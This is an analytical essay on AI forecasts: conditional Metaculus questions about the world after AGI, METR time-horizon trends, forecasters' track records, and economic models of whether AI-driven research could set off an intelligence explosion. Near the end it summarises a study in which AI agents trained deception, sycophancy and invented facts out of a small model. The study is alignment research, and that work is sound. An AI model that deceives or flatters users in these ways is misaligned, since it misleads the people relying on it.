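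A conditional forecast needs careful wording so that readers don't confuse it with a forecast that both events will happen. The title of Manifold's *Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?* contains an "if", but a trader noticed that the rules required both events for a "yes". Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and a cure would then have a 40% chance of following. The conditional forecast is 40%, but the chance of both is 20%. In a true conditional question, the organisers cancel all bets if the condition isn't met.

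### Five years after AGI

The largest set of conditional questions about the popular story is on Metaculus. *Five Years After AGI* (2024) opened on 22 July 2024 as an experimental "Focus Week" and has 33 questions, on subjects from poverty to mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). Unless a question says otherwise, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. In the announcement, *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser put the chance of doom at around 60%. To account for extinction, anyone who thinks AGI has a 60% chance of killing everyone within five years would need to multiply each of the series' hopeful probabilities by 0.4.

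| Five years after AGI | Latest figure | Forecasters | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP growth per year | 7.41% (July–October 2026) | 35 | 9.45% (June 2025) |
| Share of Americans with a job | 39.7% (July–October 2026) | 28 | 41.2% (October 2025) |
| Universal basic income | 25% (July 2026) | 181 | 35% (March 2026) |
| Widely available radical life extension | 65% (autumn 2025) | 88 | 35% (January 2025) |
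| Human mind uploading | 4.5% (July–October 2026) | 85 | 1% (November 2025) |

The growth forecast is more than double today's rate but far from explosive. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) put a quarter of the probability above 23% a year. By the second half of 2026, it put a quarter above 11.6%. The growth forecast appears to clash with Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), where the median forecast in March 2025 was that world GDP would jump by 25% in a single year about four years after AGI. But one year at 25% and four at 3% average about 7%, so both forecasts could be right.

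All these answers depend on what counts as AGI. Metaculus' main question on the subject, as Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded it in March 2026, requires a single system that can do several things:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine.
- Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
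- It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- It solves programming problems of the kind set in job interviews. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, which copies a slightly older wording, puts the pass mark at 90% on the first attempt.

The older wording also required a score of at least 75% in every exam subject, a requirement Metaculus has since dropped. Under the rules that Manifold copied, the question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

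In December 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* gave a median date of 15 April 2030. In mid-March the median had been September 2032.

The Metaculus tests leave out cost, long projects and original research, so a system could pass them and still fall well short of the human-level AI in the popular story. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put "yes" at 76%, though its creator will decide the answer by personal judgment. A weak definition also makes the five-year period before the predicted life extension start earlier. A 65% chance of radical life extension five years later is a very bold forecast if the period starts when a machine can chat convincingly and build a toy car, but a much milder one if forecasters had a country of artificial geniuses in mind.

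### A median date with a long tail

Metaculus also asks when any country will reach longevity escape velocity, with no condition about AI. In October 2025, *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) had a median of May 2054, from 142 forecasters. Half of the probability falls after the median date, and here that half is spread over centuries. In early 2025, when the median was September 2052, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of success before 2037, a 25% chance after 2151, and a 15.8% chance after 2499, if ever.

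The median would be the same whether the people in that tail expected success in 2200 or never. Leaving out the 15.8% would bring the median forward to about 2048. The average date could not be earlier than about 2120, because a few very late dates make it much later. A headline saying that forecasters expect escape velocity in the 2050s would be accurate, but it would omit the one-in-four chance that nobody now alive will see it without some other breakthrough.

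The tail also makes the median unstable. In the early 2025 forecast, each year between 2037 and the median held about 1.6 percentage points of probability, compared with only about 0.25 for each year between the median and 2151. When forecasters move a few points from the near future to "never", the median has to move many years later to make up the difference. In autumn 2025 the Metaculus median was September 2050 with 140 forecasters, and within weeks it had moved nearly four years later with 142. A year earlier it had been February 2058, as Metaculus showed beside Natalia_Mendonca's question *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*.

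### Few forecasters and little reward

According to Metaculus, its median question has 27 active forecasters, and a question with 60 or more is well populated. The growth question has 35. Its median forecast fell from 9.45% to 7.64% in 2025, while the number of forecasters rose from 32 to 33. Having more forecasters doesn't guarantee a steady forecast either. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* had a forecast of 20% in November 2025, with 80 forecasters. Longterm Wiki recorded 35% in March 2026, with 94 forecasters, and by July the forecast had fallen to 25%, with 181.

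The forecast for life extension moved most. On Metaculus it was 35% in January 2025, with 49 forecasters. That autumn, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) put it at 65%, with 88 forecasters. The newcomers may have been more hopeful than the earlier forecasters, so the rise is weak evidence that anyone learned something about medicine.

Forecasters also gain little by being right. The series has no prize money, and the life extension question does not close until 2086, by which time many of them will have died unless life extension succeeds. Metaculus does reward accuracy with scores and reputation. But AI Impacts points out that prediction markets cannot encourage correct forecasts of an outcome that prevents anyone from being paid. Scores have the same limitation. The crowd's 1% chance of human extinction within five years of AGI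 therefore deserves particular doubt, because after an extinction nobody would be left to lose points for giving too low a figure.

Some deadlines may come before the questions can be settled. Metaculus plans to settle its questions on growth and mind uploading on 1 January 2036. If AGI arrives after the start of 2031, "five years after AGI" will fall beyond that date, and Metaculus will have to extend the deadline. The site's own AGI forecast puts the chance of such a late arrival at nearly 50%.

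Small groups of forecasters can also contradict one another. In October 2025, the median forecast for when lifespans would increase by more than 0.75 years per year was June 2062. The median for escape velocity, which requires an increase of a full year per year, was eight years earlier. Lifespans cannot reach the faster rate first unless the two questions measure different populations. The organiser of the series advised people to defer to the crowd on short-range geopolitics, but to find out how forecasters were reasoning before giving much weight to some long-range numbers. That seems right, and it makes the written comments on these questions more useful than the exact dates.

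### When GDP stops measuring welfare

Forecasters like GDP because governments publish it and it usually goes along with things people want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that GDP per person correlates with life expectancy, life satisfaction and literacy. But those correlations come from economies in which most people live on what they earn from work, so they may not hold in the economy the popular story describes, where most people no longer do.

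In one growth scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), wages collapse and the economy then grows by 18% a year. Growth that fast in the United States would win MacAskill's bet, regardless of what happened to workers with no savings. Trammell and Ho warn that people without savings might be unable to support themselves after AGI, however large total output becomes. Output also includes robots that build more robots, so an economy could grow very fast for years while most of the increase went into factories and data centres.

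GDP could also understate abundance that did reach people. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. Suppose AI services make up 10% of spending, then their price falls by 99% and people use ten times as much. Spending on them falls to a tenth of what it was, or about 1% of the total. If people then double their use, measured growth rises by only about 1%, even if the services are what they value most. Free time adds nothing to GDP, and a cure for ageing adds only what people pay for it, less whatever they stop spending on care homes.

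Even the number of people could depend on how "person" is defined. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasts put world GDP per person five years after AGI at $25,700 if only biological humans count, and at $23,800 if digital ones count too. Forecasters did not expect growth to make everyone comfortable. *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?*, by will_aldred (2024), had a median forecast of 5.18, which is middling if the scale is the usual 0 to 10. The median forecast for extreme poverty was 6.47% of the world's people, or about 570 million of the 8.79 billion people forecast.

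## Check how far the capability trends reach

Of the seven steps in the popular story, human-level AI has by far the most data behind it. Researchers have tested AI models in similar ways for years. Plotting the results for one ability against each model's release date shows a capability trend. Extending that trend gives a forecast that the ability will reach a certain level by a certain date if whatever drove the improvement continues. The forecast becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the existing measurements, and it covers only the ability tested.

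### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed its central measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

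1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
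3. The AI model attempts each task six times.
4. Analysts fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve crosses 50% at the 50% horizon and 80% at the 80% horizon.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures make k about 0.8, which would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But the calculation shows that a 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs the work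 to be right every time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knew the code would be faster.

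To find the doubling time, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a line on a logarithmic scale. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

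METR (2026) acknowledged in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

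Someone who extended the seven-month trend from 50 minutes in March 2025 would have expected about six hours by November 2026. The actual figure was about 40 hours, so even a careful extrapolation over twenty months was too low by a factor of more than six.

### From three hours to a working year

On 8 May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the latest figure from its older set of tasks. The horizon must grow 12.9-fold, or 3.7 doublings, to reach 40 hours (a working week), and 645-fold, or 9.3 doublings, to reach 2,000 hours (roughly a working year). The dates in the table come from multiplying those doublings by either the recent doubling time or the longer one from 2025, and counting forward from 8 May.

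| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| 40 hours | 3.7 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 9.3 | February 2029 | October 2031 |

The November update offers a rough check on the first row. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 7.3 hours. The fast trend would have reached 10.6 hours by late November, and the slow trend 5.8 hours. The estimate doesn't fit either trend well enough to confirm it, or badly enough to rule it out.

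One doubling time is almost twice the other, but the dates they give for a year-long task are less than three years apart. Anyone who expects AI to need until 2050 for such work therefore has to argue that the trend will slow, not just that recent progress was unusually fast. *METR Time Horizons* gives one reason it might. Companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Once that training takes up a sizable fraction of the total, it can't keep growing faster than the total does. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no sign of one yet.

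Errors in the starting point have little effect on the forecast dates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some recent 50% horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. This is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates by four months on the fast trend and eight on the slow one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

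Equal multiples may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Between 2 and 30 minutes, they hardly become harder. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the growth from GPT-5's 25 minutes to Mythos Preview's 3 hours was outside that easy stretch, so the recent growth looks real. But there could be another easy or difficult stretch between a week and a year, where there are few or no measurements.

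Such measurements will be hard to get, because METR would have to pay several experts to spend a year each on the same task. The task would also have to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, since many people or copies of an AI could share them out. Real projects that take a year usually involve colleagues, changing aims and customers who dislike the first version. The last row of the table is therefore a forecast about self-contained technical projects with a clear test of success, and even for those it extends the trend to about 645 times the starting 80% horizon.

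### How forecasters have done

Panels of forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI would do on tests like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities on the same questions. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. Three days before the survey closed, Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes, which beat the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

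The same experts' median forecast for reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Both trends in the table reach eight hours by February 2027, so the median expert either expected a sharp slowdown within months or did not reason from the trend.

In the survey's fourth wave, in late 2025, experts forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. According to a reader's note, however, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them. The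 experts' forecasts were certainly too low, but the gap was only a handful of problems.

In August and September 2025, in the second wave of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes for these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

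About fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

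A forecast of 10% is not wrong just because the event happens. Several experts also thought the early dates were almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. But others wrote that these problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs, or that AI would need entirely new designs first, and the proof does contradict those reasons. The Clay Institute's president had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

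People who follow the field closely have both underestimated and overestimated progress. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within two months, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by November the figure was about 40. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was just over two. A reader replying to tdo noted that a growth curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025; it was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

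This record is a good reason to move a panel's median date earlier for questions about tests that a computer can score. It is much weaker evidence about the panel's forecasts for society, which depend on things other than test scores and mostly cannot be checked yet.

### Work that a program cannot score

Every success described so far in this section has an answer that a program can check, which is partly why AI improved so quickly at such work. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can supply one millions of times if it can tell whether code runs or a proof holds. It cannot easily do so when people disagree about what success is, or when the result takes years to appear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and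 on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

Other tests gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

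Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the two companies. For the leading models of 1 September, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. The 26.7 hours comes from a different index of AI ability and is probably too high. With the 7.3 hours worked out above, the ratio falls to about 36, close to the 33 that Naam gets by comparing the same models on both measures. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80% overall.

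Even a gap that large would add little delay if both horizons grew equally fast. Starting from 12 minutes instead of 3.1 hours adds about four doublings, which take 14 months on the fast trend and 28 on the slow one. The growth rate therefore matters more than the gap. Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but four months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

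People who expect the gap to close can reply that earlier supposed barriers fell quickly. In 2025, several of the panel's doubters pointed out that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a second version of that tier. The Riemann proof is a stronger example, because many experts had thought such a problem required a kind of creativity that AI lacked.

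The reply refutes the claim that AI can only recombine known techniques. It is weaker against Kapoor and colleagues, because both examples come from mathematics, where checking is easiest. METR's evaluation-design tasks provide more relevant evidence. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" on these tasks a year ago and now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The bar must be fairly low if staff still found no design useful, but the models did improve at something only people could judge. AI may be getting better at both easily checked work and work that needs human judgment, while the gap between the two grows.

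None of these tests measures prices, jobs or lifespans. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job, since most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Prices also depend on land, materials and energy. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon might take a few weeks to plan a drug trial that would take an expert a year to design, but it would still take years to find out whether the patients lived longer.

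## Test the step from human-level AI to self-improvement

In the popular story, human-level AI takes over AI research and keeps speeding it up. The reasoning behind that step still comes from Good's 1965 argument. Its premises are that an ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of those activities. Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

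The premises support the first conclusion, but they don't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10% better, the successor takes a year to add another 5%, the next adds 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good left out the premise that the machines' ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism, noting that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

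The gap is easy to miss because people often treat three claims as one: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up feeds itself, and that it ends in superintelligence. A technology can speed up its own development without the speed-up feeding itself. For example, engineers design new computer chips with tools that run on older ones, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that keeping hardware improving at the same rate has required far more researchers over time. Even a speed-up that does feed itself can stop short of superintelligence.

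### When a speed-up feeds itself

Economists have a standard model for this question, which Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy:

g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, which researchers usually measure by how little computing power the software needs to reach a given ability. Its growth rate is g, research effort is L, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the growth rate, because they repeat one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

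While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A, and absorbing the constant of proportion into θ, gives:

g = θ · A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. As software improves, growth now speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and stays steady if r is exactly 1.

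Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software after AI takes over needs a year. Then r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6, and 0.8 if λ is 0.4.

| Doubling | Time needed if r = 1.2 | Time needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| 3rd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| 10th | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| 20th | 3.2 months | 44.8 months |
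| First ten together | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates only gradually at first. It would need more than thirteen years to become ten times as fast. But even an infinite number of doublings in that column would take just under fifteen years, so the equation makes software infinitely good before the fifteenth year ends. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down there, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

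Automation would still matter if r were below 1. Suppose that handing research to AI made progress ten times as fast overnight, and r was 0.8 from then on. The pace would fall by about 7% with each doubling, so the tenfold boost would take 33 doublings to wear off, by which time software would be roughly ten billion times better. Someone who denies that the speed-up feeds itself can therefore still expect many years of very fast progress if the initial jump is large.

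### What the estimates of r rest on

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for Epoch AI. They measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers, and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, and only the one for language models, from about 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1.

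Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They started from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. With those figures, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

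The 17-month estimate depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but lowers λ to a more ordinary 0.70. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. A count of language papers leaves out work in other fields that language models depend on, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. They put annual growth at about 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, all as continuous rates, and gave computing power two-thirds of the weight. Dividing the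 growth of software efficiency by the weighted growth of the inputs gives an r of about 0.96. This measure has a similar flaw, since it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used.

Chan and colleagues describe biases that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Past software progress came while computing power was growing rapidly, and some advances only help at large scale, so r would probably be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training. One brilliant researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the model understates how much smarter AI would raise research effort. Better records would help, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent data on software research are uncommon.

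Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, the speed-up in AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has risen lately. The calculation is rough, but it indicates that the speed-up was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 and was getting closer.

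### The compute objection

All these models assume that more or better researchers are enough, but AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so those chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That assumes expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. These researchers could propose a huge number of experiments, but they would have to share the same chips to run them.

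The importance of this shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for total research effort is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the work of researchers, human or AI. The weights of one half are illustrative. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L). The table shows how much research effort grows as the number of researchers increases and K stays fixed.

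| Researchers multiplied by | Hard to replace chips (σ = 0.5) | In between (σ = 1) | Easy to replace chips (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |

If σ is below 1, even a million times as many researchers cannot do much more than the chips allow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion that relies on software alone. When σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. When σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1, so a share of one-third requires an r above 3. When σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed team of human researchers would also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider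 fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when chips become cheaper relative to salaries, the two inputs must be good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible. But a researcher who wants to improve the largest models may need to test ideas at close to their size, and those models have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

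Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on how much computing power went to research, so they set it at one-third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong."

Ho and Whitfill use σ = 1 as their baseline. Because computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, they divide every estimate of r by three, which puts all the central estimates below 1. Even the top of the range for language models falls from 3.2 to about 1.07. In this case, AI would speed up research considerably, but the speed-up would probably not reinforce itself.

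Supporters of a fast explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so companies might fit more and more of them onto the same chips. Both men work on AI policy and forecasting, Davidson at the research group Forethought. Their reply works for experiments of a fixed size, but if each experiment has to approach the size of the newest model, the number that companies can run stays the same, because they also use the improvements to build a more ambitious model.

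The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI researchers can learn more and more from small experiments. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from tiny ones. If they could reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand times as many, but that would be a one-time gain. An explosion requires AI to keep getting better at extrapolating. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers, and by checking how often ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Until somebody runs such tests, the compute objection is a good reason to doubt an explosion driven by software alone, but it isn't enough to rule one out.

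It is also weaker if the supply of chips keeps growing. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could set off an explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate. But chip factories take years to build, so this kind of explosion would start more slowly.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

There is now plenty of evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. A typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Chan and colleagues cite later Anthropic figures in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

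Anthropic says its figure of eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in progress. A July 2026 note from METR suggests that AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing, and that much of the new code may be work nobody would have bothered with before, worth perhaps 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. Better measures are scarce. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model.

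Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would leave open how much faster AI itself improves. The METR note guesses that overall progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic claimed that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed, which would mean researchers about 40 times as productive. The compute objection applies here on a small scale. If σ is 1 and labour's share is one-third, researchers must become eight times as productive to double progress, since the cube root of eight is two. If researchers really are four times as productive, a simple power law makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's figure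 and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's.

The test scores alone don't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's own analysis of its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated acceleration depends heavily on when the trend is assumed to have changed. Growth became 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came one model later, with Opus 4.6. Either increase could be due as much to extra chips as to AI researchers.

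Controlled experiments are smaller but easier to interpret. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to train ten bad behaviors out of a small open model, one at a time. The behaviors included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times the size.

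For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers, who had up to eight hours each, could not test or revise their ideas, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The difference in cost may matter more. An AI agent used about $4 of computing an hour, and the researchers were paid $150. In another 30 runs that started from a human idea, the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction.

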